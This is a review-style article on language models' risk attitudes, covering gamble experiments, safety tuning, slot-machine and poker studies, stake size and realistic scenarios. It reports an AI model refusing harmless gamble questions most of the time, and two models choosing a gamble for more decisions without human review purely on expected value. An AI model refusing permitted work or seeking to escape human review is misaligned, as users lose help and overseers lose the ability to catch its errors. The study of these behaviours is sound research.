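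This decline disappeared in every model but o3-mini when the prompt included examples of other students and their grades. But the examples helped only when they resembled the student whose grade was being predicted. Gema and colleagues rearranged the data into groups so that students who studied more had lower grades within each group but higher grades overall. The typical error was about 0.2 grade points when the examples came from the student's own group and more than 1.2 when they came from another, and extra reasoning did not reduce the error. As in hindsight neglect, accurate examples misled the models because they were not representative.

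A later study, *Lost in the Noise* (2026), suggests that longer reasoning reduces accuracy on more tasks when the prompt contains misleading material. It compared shorter and longer answers to the same questions, with and without such material. Longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and for every model when the material was present. When it was absent, they were more accurate on two benchmarks, including one for customer-service agents, and less accurate on two others. The study sorted answers by length rather than controlling how long the models reasoned, so confusion may again have made some answers longer.

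These results are compatible with the finding that a higher reasoning setting made choices between gambles more consistent, because those prompts contained only relevant information, the payoffs and the odds. Gema and colleagues likewise found no decline on standard arithmetic problems. More reasoning seems to help when a model has to combine a few relevant numbers, but to be more likely to cause errors when the model must first decide which numbers are relevant. Simple gambles don't test that second skill, so a reasoning model can look safer on them than it would be with a long financial document.

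## Do more capable models take more risk?

On simple gambles, newer models usually take more risk than older ones, mainly because they turn down fewer good bets out of caution. There is little evidence that they have become risk-seeking. Tuning a model for good behaviour seems to make it more cautious, though the best evidence for this comes from one small model. The most reckless gambling in the research comes from older and smaller models playing a slot machine on which players lose money on average.

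### Losing caution or seeking risk

How often a model gambles doesn't show whether its decisions have improved. A 50% chance of winning 20 tokens is worth 10 tokens on average. A model that used to value this gamble at 7 tokens and now values it at 10 will gamble more often, because it no longer prefers a sure 8 or 9 tokens. This change raises its expected payoff. A model that became risk-seeking enough to turn down a sure 12 tokens for the same gamble would also gamble more often, but its expected payoff would fall.

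In the OpenAI series that Mikaelson and colleagues tested, the full-size models' readings rose to the level of perfect risk neutrality but no higher. A more direct check is to compare how often a model mistakenly refuses a gamble with the higher expected value and how often it mistakenly takes one with the lower. A model that answers at random makes both mistakes equally often, a risk-averse model makes more of the first, and a risk-seeking model makes more of the second. The table gives both rates for the nine models in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*.

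| Model | Refused the better gamble | Took the worse gamble |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 17% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 68% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.2, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2.5 | 0.1–6% | 0.2–10% |

Only GPT-4o mini, one of the oldest models in the group, clearly leans towards bad gambles. The five models in the last row rarely make either mistake.

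Some evidence suggests that one developer's models briefly took too much risk. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 a task with 90 choices between a sure number of points and an even-odds gamble. Each model played 30 times and was told to maximise its points. GPT-4o gambled more than GPT-4, and GPT-4.1 gambled more still, about as often as the 747 people who had played an earlier version. A player who maximised expected value would gamble on 55% of the choices, but a player could match that rate while choosing the wrong gambles.

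The team therefore fitted a version of prospect theory to the choices. Curvature, its measure of risk aversion, did not change significantly across the four models, but loss aversion did, falling from a high level in GPT-3.5 to neutral or slightly below in GPT-4.1. A loss-aversion multiplier below 1 would be risk-seeking in the strict sense. At 0.8, for example, a model would value a coin flip that wins 9 points or loses 10 at 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 10, or +0.5 points, although the flip loses half a point on average.

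The fitted formula also includes a term for gambling regardless of value. If this term is 0.1, the model takes at least 10% of gambles on gains, however bad they are. The term was negative for GPT-4 and GPT-4o but positive for GPT-4.1. This is only a weak warning sign, because the team estimated five parameters from just 90 choices per session. The trend also does not seem to have continued. In the study of nine models, the loss-aversion multiplier ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, and GPT-5 nano's was just above 1.

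### Tuning for good behaviour makes models cautious

Developers tune models to be helpful, honest and harmless as well as capable, which could affect how the models treat risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk attitudes of 50 models, many of them small and open. Each model did five tasks 100 times each: it chose a label for its own attitude, rated its willingness to take risks, bet part of $10 on a gamble, picked one of six gambles, and divided money between a share index fund and government bonds.

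Attitudes toward risk varied widely, even within model families. Models that ranked as safer on a public leaderboard also tended to be more risk-averse, but risk aversion explained only about 9% of the variation in the rankings. To test for a causal effect, the team tuned five models on 178 pairs of good and bad answers to users' questions. In one pair, the good answer refuses to explain how to make a bomb and the bad one gives instructions.

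Mistral 7B, an early open model with few safeguards, changed the most. It answered about half of the ethics test questions correctly before tuning and nearly all of them afterwards. The table shows its average choices and those of a risk-neutral chooser.

| Task | Before tuning | After tuning | Risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 4.05 | – |
| Dollars bet, out of 10 | 5.65 | 1.05 | 10 |
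| Gamble chosen, from 1 (safest) to 6 (riskiest) | 4.05 | 2.00 | 5 or 6 |
| Share put in the index fund, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 3.49 | 10 |

I added the last column, and it changes how I read the result. The $10 bet has a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the stake and a 67% chance of losing it. If the winnings come on top of the stake, each dollar bet gains about 16 cents on average (0.33 × 2.5 − 0.67), so a risk-neutral chooser would bet everything. Mistral was already too cautious by that standard, and tuning made it more cautious. These tasks can hardly detect risk-seeking, because none of them offers a riskier option with a lower expected return.

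Across the five models, Ouyang and colleagues estimated

change in risk-taking = a + b × change in ethics score

and report that a 10% rise in ethics scores cuts risk appetite by 2% to 8%, depending on the task. The 10% is a rise of ten percentage points in the share of ethics questions answered correctly. For the $10 bet, it went with a bet about 81 cents smaller, which the team counts as an 8% fall.

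That estimate relies heavily on Mistral, whose ethics score rose by about 47 points. GPT-4o already scored above 90% on each part of the ethics test, so its score and its risk-taking barely changed. The estimate also rests on only five models, though each did every task 500 times. Tuning cut Mistral's score on a sentiment test from 70% to 17%, so the model may have become more negative in general. Comparing the tuned Mistral with a copy tuned on an equal amount of unrelated text would help show whether the ethical content was responsible.

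Ouyang and colleagues also told the models to be risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. The fully tuned Mistral bet nothing under all three instructions, which the researchers interpret as lasting caution. But a copy tuned only for harmlessness bet $9.00, $4.39 and $0.10 respectively, following the instructions more closely than the original model did. Perhaps the full tuning damaged the model's ability to follow such instructions. In the index-fund task, the fully tuned model invested slightly more when told to be risk-averse than when told to be risk-neutral, which is hard to explain as caution.

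### What happened to the investment forecasts

The team then used the Mistral models to read transcripts of earnings calls, in which company managers discuss results with investors. The transcripts came from S&P 500 companies between 2015 and 2019. For each passage, the model judged how the company planned to change its capital spending over the next year. Answers ranged from −1 for a substantial decrease to +1 for a substantial increase, with 0 for no change or no relevant information.

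The average score was 0.124 for the original model, 0.050 for the one tuned for harmlessness, and 0.001 for the one tuned on all three qualities. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that heavily tuned models could lead companies to invest too little. The scores of the original and honesty-tuned models had a statistically significant relationship with actual spending two quarters later, but those of the fully tuned model did not.

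The honesty-tuned model had the largest coefficient, 0.53 compared with 0.06 for the original. A model whose scores vary less can get a larger coefficient from the same information, so this gap doesn't show that the honesty-tuned model's forecasts were nine times better. The regressions explained 87.3% of the variation in spending whichever model supplied the scores, so most of that must come from the other variables, such as cash flow and debt.

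I also doubt that risk aversion explains the fall in the scores. The model's task was to report what managers planned to do, and a cautious reader should report the same plans as a bold one. A score near zero suggests that the fully tuned model often failed to find the plans or expected them not to be carried out. In a smaller test on 500 transcripts, the scores of all five fully tuned models fell close to zero. These included GPT-4o, whose ethics score and attitude to risk had hardly changed, so the tuning must have affected something else as well. The cost to an investor could be just as large, but the remedy would be to improve the model's forecasting rather than to make it take more risk.

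### Before and after post-training

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, compared post-trained models with models that had only learned to predict text. They gave the models a 13-question test from financial planning, on which higher scores mean more tolerance for risk, and asked the questions in a neutral, an aggressive and a cautious tone. They also recorded each model's choices between random gambles and checked how many new choices the best of several utility functions could predict.

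| Model | Neutral tone | Aggressive tone | Cautious tone | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before post-training | 27.8 | 31.2 | 21.4 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, conversational | 25.6 | 42.2 | 14.7 | 94% |
| Llama 8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 24.9 | 31.4 | 21.5 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, before post-training | 26.9 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, conversational | 22.7 | 44.6 | 15.9 | 83% |
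| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematical | 27.8 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 74% |

With a neutral tone, the conversational models scored two to four points lower than their untuned counterparts, though all six models stayed in the test's "average" band. Ouyang and colleagues found a difference in the same direction. Ordinary post-training had a larger effect on steerability. The gap between the aggressive and cautious scores grew from 10 points to 27 in Llama and from 20 to 29 in Qwen, so these models became easier to steer in either direction. The full ethics tuning, by contrast, made Mistral almost impossible to steer.

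A high score on this test doesn't show risk-seeking either. One question offers a choice of $1,000 for sure, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 or a 5% chance of $100,000. The last option earns the most points for risk tolerance, but it also has the highest expected value, at $5,000.

The low figures for the two mathematical and reasoning models seem to conflict with the finding by Ge and colleagues that such models are highly predictable. Part of the gap could arise because some of the random gambles had equal expected values, so risk neutrality would not predict a choice. However, Wang, Li and Chen suggest that these models follow a more complicated decision rule than any they fitted.

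### Can capability be separated from caution?

Developers usually increase capability and safety training together, so comparisons between released models can't separate their effects. For example, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was more risk-averse than GPT-3.5. They note that it also ranked as safer, but it was more capable too.

Their tuning experiment comes closer to separating caution from ability. It changed the models' caution but left their scores on a short intelligence test roughly the same. GPT-4o's score went from 83% to 79%, for example, and Llama's from 38% to 42%. Caution can therefore change a great deal without much change in measured ability, at least in a small model.

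The trend across generations is weaker evidence about the reverse case. If developers have kept up their safety training, and that training makes models cautious, newer models should have become more risk-averse, but the full-size OpenAI models became less so. On those assumptions, something else in their development must have outweighed the effect of safety training, most likely a stronger tendency to calculate expected value. The balance between these effects may differ between developers, since Claude Opus 5 is both highly capable and strongly risk-averse in some scenarios (see the next section).

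A proper test would make four copies of one untuned model and give one reasoning training, one safety training, one both and one neither. It would then present all four with the same gambles. None of these studies did this, so the size of each training effect in a modern model is still unknown.

### A slot machine that returns 90 cents on the dollar

In the experiments so far, each choice stood alone or had little effect on the next. Real gamblers often bet repeatedly, and a loss may change how they bet next. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) tested this in language models with a simulated slot machine in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*. The paper, since revised for NeurIPS 2026, uses "addiction-like" to describe betting patterns and does not claim that models feel cravings.

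The model starts with $100 and can stop whenever it likes. A bet has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so a $10 bet returns $9 on average. A player who wants the highest expected payoff should stop before the first bet, and one who knows the odds and bets anyway is risk-seeking in the strict sense. Each model played 1,600 games in which every bet was $10 and another 1,600 in which it could choose any amount from $5 to $100. The games used 32 versions of the prompt.

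| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt with free bets | Average loss with free bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $27 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 21.3% | $11 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 6.3% | $7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $17 |

Some of the difference between the two rules is arithmetic. With $10 bets, a model needs at least ten losses to go bankrupt, while a single $100 bet has a 70% chance of ending the game. The bankruptcy rate is also an imperfect measure of how much a model loses. Claude 3.5 Haiku went bankrupt less than half as often as Gemini but lost almost twice as much, because it played about 28 rounds a game compared with Gemini's four.

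The table shows no clear link between capability and risk-taking. The two small open models, Llama and Gemma, had the highest and lowest bankruptcy rates. GPT-4.1 mini had a lower rate than the older GPT-4o mini, but that is only one pair.

To separate the effect of choosing a bet from the effect of being able to bet more, Lee and colleagues next compared games with a fixed bet to games where the model could choose a bet up to that amount. Three models still went bankrupt more often, on average, when they could choose. With a $70 limit, GPT-4o mini went bankrupt in none of the fixed-bet games and 40% of the games where it chose, although its average chosen bet was only $21. When the bet was fixed at $70, it usually declined to play, and it never bet again after a first loss.

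An experiment with Llama located the effect more precisely. When the environment set each bet at $70, Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games. When it chose one amount at the start and had to keep to it, the figure was 5%. When it could choose a new amount every round, the figure jumped to 85%. Its average bet fell from $68 to $31, but it played about 16 rounds instead of one. It therefore staked about $490 a game instead of about $68, and the machine keeps 10% of whatever a player stakes. (A later section covers how bet size affects the risk of ruin even when the odds are good.)

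### Did the models chase losses?

Models that could choose their bets raised the share of their balance that they staked by 58% on average after one loss and by 28% after a win. With fixed bets, the share rose by 10% after one loss.

These figures overstate how much the models increased their bets. A player who loses $20 out of $100 and bets $20 again has gone from staking 20% of the balance to 25%, a relative rise of 25%, even though the bet is the same size. The measure also counts any fall as zero, so bets that vary at random will produce a positive score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge the first problem and describe the measure as exposure to risk after a loss. The models' written reasons give some further support, since words about recovering losses became more common with free betting in five of the six models.

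Asking the models to set their own target also led to more gambling. In a second game, each round offered a safe exit and three gambles of varying risk. In the version for the open models, the gambles were a 10% chance of nine times the stake, a 25% chance of 3.6 times or a 50% chance of 1.8 times, all of which lose 10% of the stake on average. When the models set their own target, the bankruptcy rate across the six models rose from about 19% to 36%, and models often raised the target as they played.

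This game tests for risk-seeking more directly, because the safest and riskiest gambles have the same expected loss. Even without a target, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the riskiest option in 88% of its decisions. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it in under 2% and Gemma in under 1%. Some models therefore seem to seek risk, while others just play a losing game too often.

Even when the slot-machine prompts stated both the payout and the chance of winning, Llama went bankrupt in 79% of free-betting games and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 32%. But among prompts with the same number of additions, stating the odds lowered bankruptcy by five to eight percentage points.

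Telling models that the game had a negative expected value and that stopping at once was best helped much more. In a separate run with a $70 limit, the bankruptcy rate with free bets fell from 32% to 2% in Gemini, from 15% to zero in Gemma, and from 82% to 47% in Llama. Gemini and Gemma may therefore have failed to work out that they should stop, while Llama often kept playing even after being told that stopping was best.

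### Looking for the gambler inside the model

The researchers could examine the internal activations of Llama and Gemma. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks these activations into many simpler features, and tried to predict how aggressively each model was about to bet. After they removed the influence of the balance and the round number, the features explained 11% of the remaining variation in Llama's slot-machine bets and 17% in Gemma's. The activations therefore contain some information about the coming bet, but too little to warn reliably of an aggressive one.

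Pushing the activations along the direction that best predicted the bets did not change the bets. The team then built another direction by subtracting the average activations in cautious rounds from those in bold ones. Adding this direction made both models bet a larger share of their balance, and removing it made them bet less. In Gemma, a direction from one game often worked in another, but only seven of ten such tests came out as predicted, and the team had set a target of eight in advance.

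No published study seems to have repeated the slot-machine experiment on 2026 models, and Lee and colleagues leave the most advanced models to future work. The closest follow-up is *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), in which GPT-4.1 gambled while role-playing people in different economic circumstances. The assigned character strongly affected how long GPT-4.1 played, and the model's beliefs changed little with experience. These results mostly concern role-play, and GPT-4.1 dates from 2025. Models that calculate expected value as readily as GPT-5.6 does should refuse to play the slot machine when the odds are stated. It is unclear whether they would also refuse after a run of losses, with a target to reach and no stated odds.

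### Six frontier models at the poker table

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on how 2026 models behave in a long game where they must judge the odds themselves. Six models played no-limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which a player may bet all their chips at any time. The study measured how often each model chose to put chips in before the first shared cards appeared, and how often it raised at that stage.

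Each model first played against copies of itself for 30 sessions of 100 hands. GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands and raised in about 21%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered 18% to 23% and raised in 6% to 15%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro were in between. The differences between models were larger than the variation from session to session. When the six played one another, four kept roughly the same style, but GPT-5.4 played more boldly and Gemini more cautiously.

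Recent models have become more alike on simple gambles, but models of the same generation can still differ by a factor of two or more in how often they enter a risky poker hand. One likely reason is that any of them can calculate the expected value of a coin flip for 20 tokens, whereas the value of a poker hand depends on hidden cards and what the opponents will do.

Entering more hands is not risk-seeking in the strict sense, because folding can also have the lower expected value. GPT-5.4 won 31% of the hands at the mixed table and Gemini won 8%, where an equal share would be 17%. But the study reports only the chips models gained in hands they won, not the chips they lost in other hands, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4's bolder play was profitable. In *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026), where six other models played 5,000 hands, entering many hands did not by itself lead to higher returns.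 Gemini 3 Flash won the most, about 32 chips a hand, but its results varied widely between tables.

Rong and colleagues also raised the forced bets, called blinds, from 10 chips to as many as 200, while each player still started with 1,000. Every model except Gemini, which hardly changed, entered fewer hands. GPT-5.4 mostly cut back on raising. Models also usually became more cautious when they had fewer chips than the rest, with no sign of the desperate betting seen at the slot machine. This caution may have been unwise, because folding loses more chips when the blinds are higher. If the small blind is half the big one, a player who always folds loses an average of 50 chips a hand at the highest level, 20 times the 2.5 lost at the lowest.

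## Does a risk attitude measured on small test gambles carry over to larger stakes and real settings?

A risk attitude measured on small gambles carries over only in part. Most of the poker-playing models became more cautious when the forced bets rose, and several frontier models become more cautious on simple gambles as the sums grow. Some also become more cautious when the payoff goes to a person, or when a story explains what the numbers represent. The ranking of models from cautious to bold seems to carry over better than the amount of risk each one takes. Asking a model about its attitude to risk is not a reliable substitute for testing it.

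### From $10 to $10 million

Mikaelson and colleagues report results for six models on a gamble with even odds of paying 0.5 or 1.5 times its expected value. The smallest version pays $5 or $15, and the largest pays $5 million or $15 million. The table's last column gives the sure amount that each model values as much as the largest gamble.

| Model | Risk premium at $10 | Risk premium at $10 million | Sure equivalent of the largest gamble |
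|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0% | about −8% | $9.2 million |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about −5% | about −15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Opus 5 | about −5% | about −15% | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −10% | −24% | $7.6 million |
| Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero | $9.6–10.4 million |

Although GPT-5.6 was almost perfectly risk-neutral on the 20-token gamble, it would accept a sure $9.3 million over a gamble worth $10 million on average. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a risk-neutral fund manager who tries a model on a small sum before handing over the whole portfolio. The model would appear risk-neutral in the trial, but its caution with the full portfolio would lower the manager's expected returns.

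Caution that grows with the stakes can be perfectly coherent. Suppose someone's utility is the logarithm of their total wealth, so that every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. If they already own W million dollars, their certainty equivalent for the largest gamble, in millions, is

CE = √((W + 5)(W + 15)) − W

Setting W to 6 gives 9.2, the same value as GPT-5.6. A person with this utility function and a fortune of $6 million would be almost exactly risk-neutral about the $10 gamble, because a few dollars hardly change their wealth. One ordinary utility function therefore fits GPT-5.6 at both small and large stakes.

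Sonnet 5 is harder to explain this way. A more sharply curved function, −1/wealth, produces Sonnet 5's $7.6 million for someone who owns about $400,000, but that person would also be risk-neutral over $10. Someone would have to own only about $15 in total to give up 10% on the smallest gamble.

The prompt for the experiment in the last row printed the gamble's expected value, which may have given Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 the answer, so that row isn't good evidence that weaker models are more consistent. In a separate set of bare gambles worth $4 to $200, Llama 4 became more cautious as the stakes rose, and it valued an even chance of $400 or nothing at only about $123. On the gambles with the widest spread, Qwen3-8B chose every sure amount offered, down to the smallest.

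Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why the frontier models react to the stakes. The models may have learned the pattern from text about people, who become more risk-averse when large sums of real money are involved. Post-training may also have taught them to be more careful when a decision has larger consequences.

### Whose tokens are they?

The team also varied whether the tokens from the 20-token gamble would go to the model itself, a person or another AI system. When the model decided for someone else, the team prompted it to estimate what the recipient would prefer. The table gives the certainty equivalents for six of the nine models.

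| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

Kimi K3 usually accepted a sure 8 tokens when choosing for a person but required 10 when choosing for itself. GPT-5.6 made the same choices whoever the recipient was, and Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3-8B showed no meaningful difference.

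Llama 4's shift may be harmless, since all three of its readings are within the range a risk-neutral chooser can produce just by breaking the tie at 10 tokens differently. But Kimi K3 and Opus 5 give up expected tokens when they choose for a person.

That sacrifice may be what the prompt asked for. People are usually risk-averse, and they are often more cautious still when they decide for others, so a model that tries to estimate a person's preferences should move towards the sure amount. GPT-5.6's identical answers suggest that it made no such estimate and simply compared averages. (A later section asks what the person should want.)

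In a second phase, the researchers gave the tokens consequences. An AI recipient's tokens would bring it more processors or steer its future behaviour more strongly towards helpfulness, while a person's tokens were worth $10 each. Of the 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable shift, 18 of them towards caution. GPT-5.6 again did not shift, which agrees with its results on the dollar gambles, since the token gamble was now worth only $100 on average.

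The two effects seem to be additive. Gemini's certainty equivalent fell by 0.39 tokens when the recipient became a person and by another 0.67 when the tokens became money, and the combined change was 1.06. If this holds more widely, a tester could predict a model's behaviour in some new settings by measuring the effect of each change separately. The tester would still have to check the direction of each effect, because Kimi K3 became slightly less cautious when a person's tokens became money.

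### A pension fund and an AI's autonomy

The benchmark's thirteen realistic scenarios put the same kind of gamble into a story. Most models stayed close to risk-neutral in most of them. Claude Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six, with risk premiums below −20%. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were strongly risk-averse in only one, in which a teachers' pension fund chooses between a sure return and an even chance of 12% or 2% a year.

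When the sure return was 6%, Opus 5 calculated that a dollar would grow in ten years to $1.79 in the safe fund and to an average of $2.16 in the risky one, but it chose the safe fund. It wrote that the scheme owes teachers fixed pensions, so a shortfall would hurt them more than an equal surplus would help, and that they had not agreed to stake their retirement on a coin flip. It also wrote that it would have preferred to split the money between the funds, which the question did not allow.

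GPT-5.6 and Gemini also took the safe fund when it offered 5.5%, and gave similar but shorter reasons. GPT-5.6 called the safe fund more prudent. Gemini wrote that extra money adds less to a retiree's well-being once basic needs are covered. So two models that nearly always follow expected value did not follow it here. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the models' training text contains a lot of specific advice about wise investing, which the models can apply to a pension fund but not to an unfamiliar gamble.

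Opus 5 did not always apply the advice in the same way. With a sure return of 5%, it chose the safe fund in one answer and the risky fund in another. Both answers used a standard scale of risk aversion, γ, on which 0 is neutral and logarithmic utility is 1. The sure sum that is as good as the risky fund after ten years, for each dollar invested, is

(0.5 × 3.106^(1−γ) + 0.5 × 1.219^(1−γ))^(1/(1−γ))

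The safe fund turns a dollar into $1.63. One answer correctly stated that the safe fund is better with γ at about 5, where the risky fund is worth only $1.44. The other answer stated that the risky fund is better even with γ at 10, and equivalent to a sure return of 5.9% a year. The correct figure is 2.8%. Opus 5 probably did not compound the returns, since 5.9% is correct for a single year. If the written working guided the choice, this error helped put the teachers' money in the risky fund.

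The clearest examples of models only computing expected value come from another scenario, in which an AI system chooses between two sets of rules. One set lets it make a fixed number of decisions out of every 100 without human review, and the other gives it an even chance of 80 or 10 such decisions. When the fixed number was 34, GPT-5.6 and Gemini calculated that the gamble averaged 45 and chose it, without evaluating whether more unreviewed decisions would be good.

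Opus 5 had a worse guaranteed offer, only 14, and calculated the same average of 45 for the gamble, but it took the 14. It wrote that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake, and that human review catches errors it cannot detect itself. This scenario produced the largest shift in the study, lowering Opus 5's normalised certainty equivalent to near zero, 0.44 below the level predicted by its choices between bare gambles. At that level, Opus 5 would accept almost any guaranteed number instead of the gamble.

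This may not be risk aversion. The ladder counts every additional unreviewed decision as a gain, which Opus 5 disputed. Someone who sees no benefit in a larger number loses nothing by turning down a gamble on it. The same doubt applies to the scenario about an AI system's reach, where Opus 5 had its second-largest shift. Opus 5's caution in the pension scenario is better evidence of an attitude to risk, because everyone agrees that more money is better.

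### Claude Opus 5 and the refusals of Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 5, a frontier model from 2026, was more cautious in nine of the thirteen scenarios than its choices between bare gambles predict. Claude Sonnet 5, from the same developer and generation, showed no significant shift in the main analysis. Greater capability therefore doesn't automatically produce the move towards risk neutrality seen across generations, as Mikaelson and colleagues also conclude. Differences in post-training could explain why the two models differ, but the study can't test this.

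Its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that the team left it out of the main analysis. It refused every time when the tokens were its own, even if they had no consequence, and 69% of the time when they were a person's. It refused 70% of the time in scenarios about AI systems, compared with 33% in those about human affairs. It also refused up to a third of the time on some gambles with no story, whereas Opus 5 had answered all 17,750 prompts of that kind.

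The refusals depended heavily on how the choice was presented. In the scenario about unreviewed decisions, Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Mikaelson and colleagues say the model shows more extreme risk aversion, but a risk-averse chooser would take the sure tokens. The refusals came from a safety filter that returned a code without a reason, so they may not involve any weighing of risks. The team also suggests that frontier models are drifting towards two extremes, refusal and stubborn neutrality, but Opus 5.5 is its only evidence for the drift towards refusal.

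An agent that always demands a premium for risk is easier to rely on than one that decides or refuses depending on which option it reads first, because a client can predict the caution and allow for it.

### Telling judgement from noise

A change of setting is a good reason to choose differently if it changes what the outcomes are worth. For example, a loss is worse if a scheme has promised the money to pensioners, and the value of a payoff depends on what its recipient wants. The order of the options doesn't affect what the outcomes are worth, so swapping them is an easy first test of whether a model changes its choices without good reason.

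Opus 5 does poorly on that test. Swapping the order of the options in the 20-token gamble moved its certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, almost as much as the 1.12-token difference between choosing for itself and choosing for a person. The comparison of recipients balanced the two orders, so position did not cause that difference. But a user who asks only once gets an answer affected by both order and recipient. Order had no effect on the choices of GPT-5.6 and Gemini in this gamble.

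Gemini may be less consistent in the pension scenario. With the safe fund returning 5%, it chose that fund in one published answer and the risky fund in another, each time picking the option listed first. It justified the safe choice by the danger of a poor decade, and the risky one by the near certainty that 5% would fall short of the scheme's target. Two answers prove little, but they show that a model can argue sensibly for either choice.

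Such reversals matter less when the options are close in value. In the portfolio choices that Buchanan and Foster studied, an option's position affected the model's choice most when the model was nearly indifferent, and a reversal near that point leaves the client only slightly worse off by the model's own standards. If a model reverses its choice even when one option is much better, its choices don't reflect a stable preference.

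A stricter test would vary the pension scheme's finances, which ought to affect the choice. A scheme with a large surplus can survive ten years at 2%, while one that barely covers its promises cannot, so a model with good judgement should choose the risky fund more readily for the first. Mikaelson and colleagues left the scheme's finances out of the prompt, so their results can't distinguish a model whose caution depends on the reasons pension funds need it from one that has learned to sound cautious whenever a question mentions pensions.

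Researchers who deliberately train a risk attitude into a model also find that it carries over unevenly. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wanted agents for which extra resources soon have little value, because people could then afford to pay a misaligned agent to cooperate. Their target was the utility function −e^(−0.01x), with x in dollars, under which an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth about $38. They trained four open models on a written description of this character, using varied situations that did not present menus of numerical gambles.

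In the two Gemma models, the trained attitude carried over strongly to choices about computing time, but more weakly to choices about lives saved and money for another user. Dhoot and colleagues also trained models directly on multiple-choice gambles with small stakes. When questions took other forms, the Qwen models trained this way made the target choice only 46% to 57% of the time, compared with 90% or more for the best models trained on the description. When asked to divide a budget freely, the models trained on multiple choice often put all of it into the gamble.

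### Do cautious models stay the cautious ones?

A weaker kind of consistency would still be useful. A model that is more cautious than another at investing might also be more cautious in medicine, even if both models behave differently in the two settings. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested this by having six models and 100 people fly a simulated drone past obstacles in an unpredictable wind, judge how urgently patients needed treatment, and divide money among three assets of different volatility.

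In each task, participants rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made decisions, which the researchers sorted into five classes from most cautious to boldest. They then fitted a curve for the expected decision at each level of perceived danger and used the curve's average height as the measure of risk attitude. This separates a model that goes ahead because it rates the danger low from one that rates the danger high and goes ahead anyway.

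Five of the six models kept the same order in all three tasks. From most to least cautious, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 Max and GPT-5.2. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest model in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. If the orders were random, five given models would keep the same order in all three tasks only once in 14,400 times. The researchers chose which model to leave out after seeing the results, which weakens the evidence somewhat, but chance is still unlikely to explain the agreement.

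The drone task is the least convincing of the three. It counts moves towards the goal as bold and moves up or down as cautious corrections for the wind. But the wind blows along the drone's route, so moving up or down can't correct for it. Such moves may mostly show how a model gets around walls, and Grok 4's odd result could reflect its navigation more than its attitude to risk. Participants also rated the danger only after the flight, too late for the rating to influence their decisions.

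A stable ranking of models also does not show how much risk a model will take in a new task. Sun and colleagues found that the order of the models by sensitivity to rising danger changed across tasks. The ranking by caution can change too. In the study by Mikaelson and colleagues, Sonnet 5 was more cautious than Opus 5 at stakes of both $10 and $10 million, but Opus 5 was much more cautious than Sonnet 5 in the realistic scenarios.

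Sun and colleagues conclude that capability and risk attitude are independent, because models with similar benchmark scores differed in their attitudes. This shows that capability alone doesn't determine risk attitude. To show that capability has no effect, they would need to compare models that differ widely in capability, but they tested only leading models from about the same period.

The models also covered a narrower range of risk attitudes than the people did, which Sun and colleagues attribute to alignment training. But six models would usually span a narrower range than 100 people, and the study tested none of them without that training. According to the University of Florida's *AI with attitude?* (2026), the group has since found significant differences in risk attitude before and after training on human feedback. The group also asked experts to rank unlabelled records of models'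 decisions by riskiness, and the experts often misjudged how much risk a model would take.

### Asking the model

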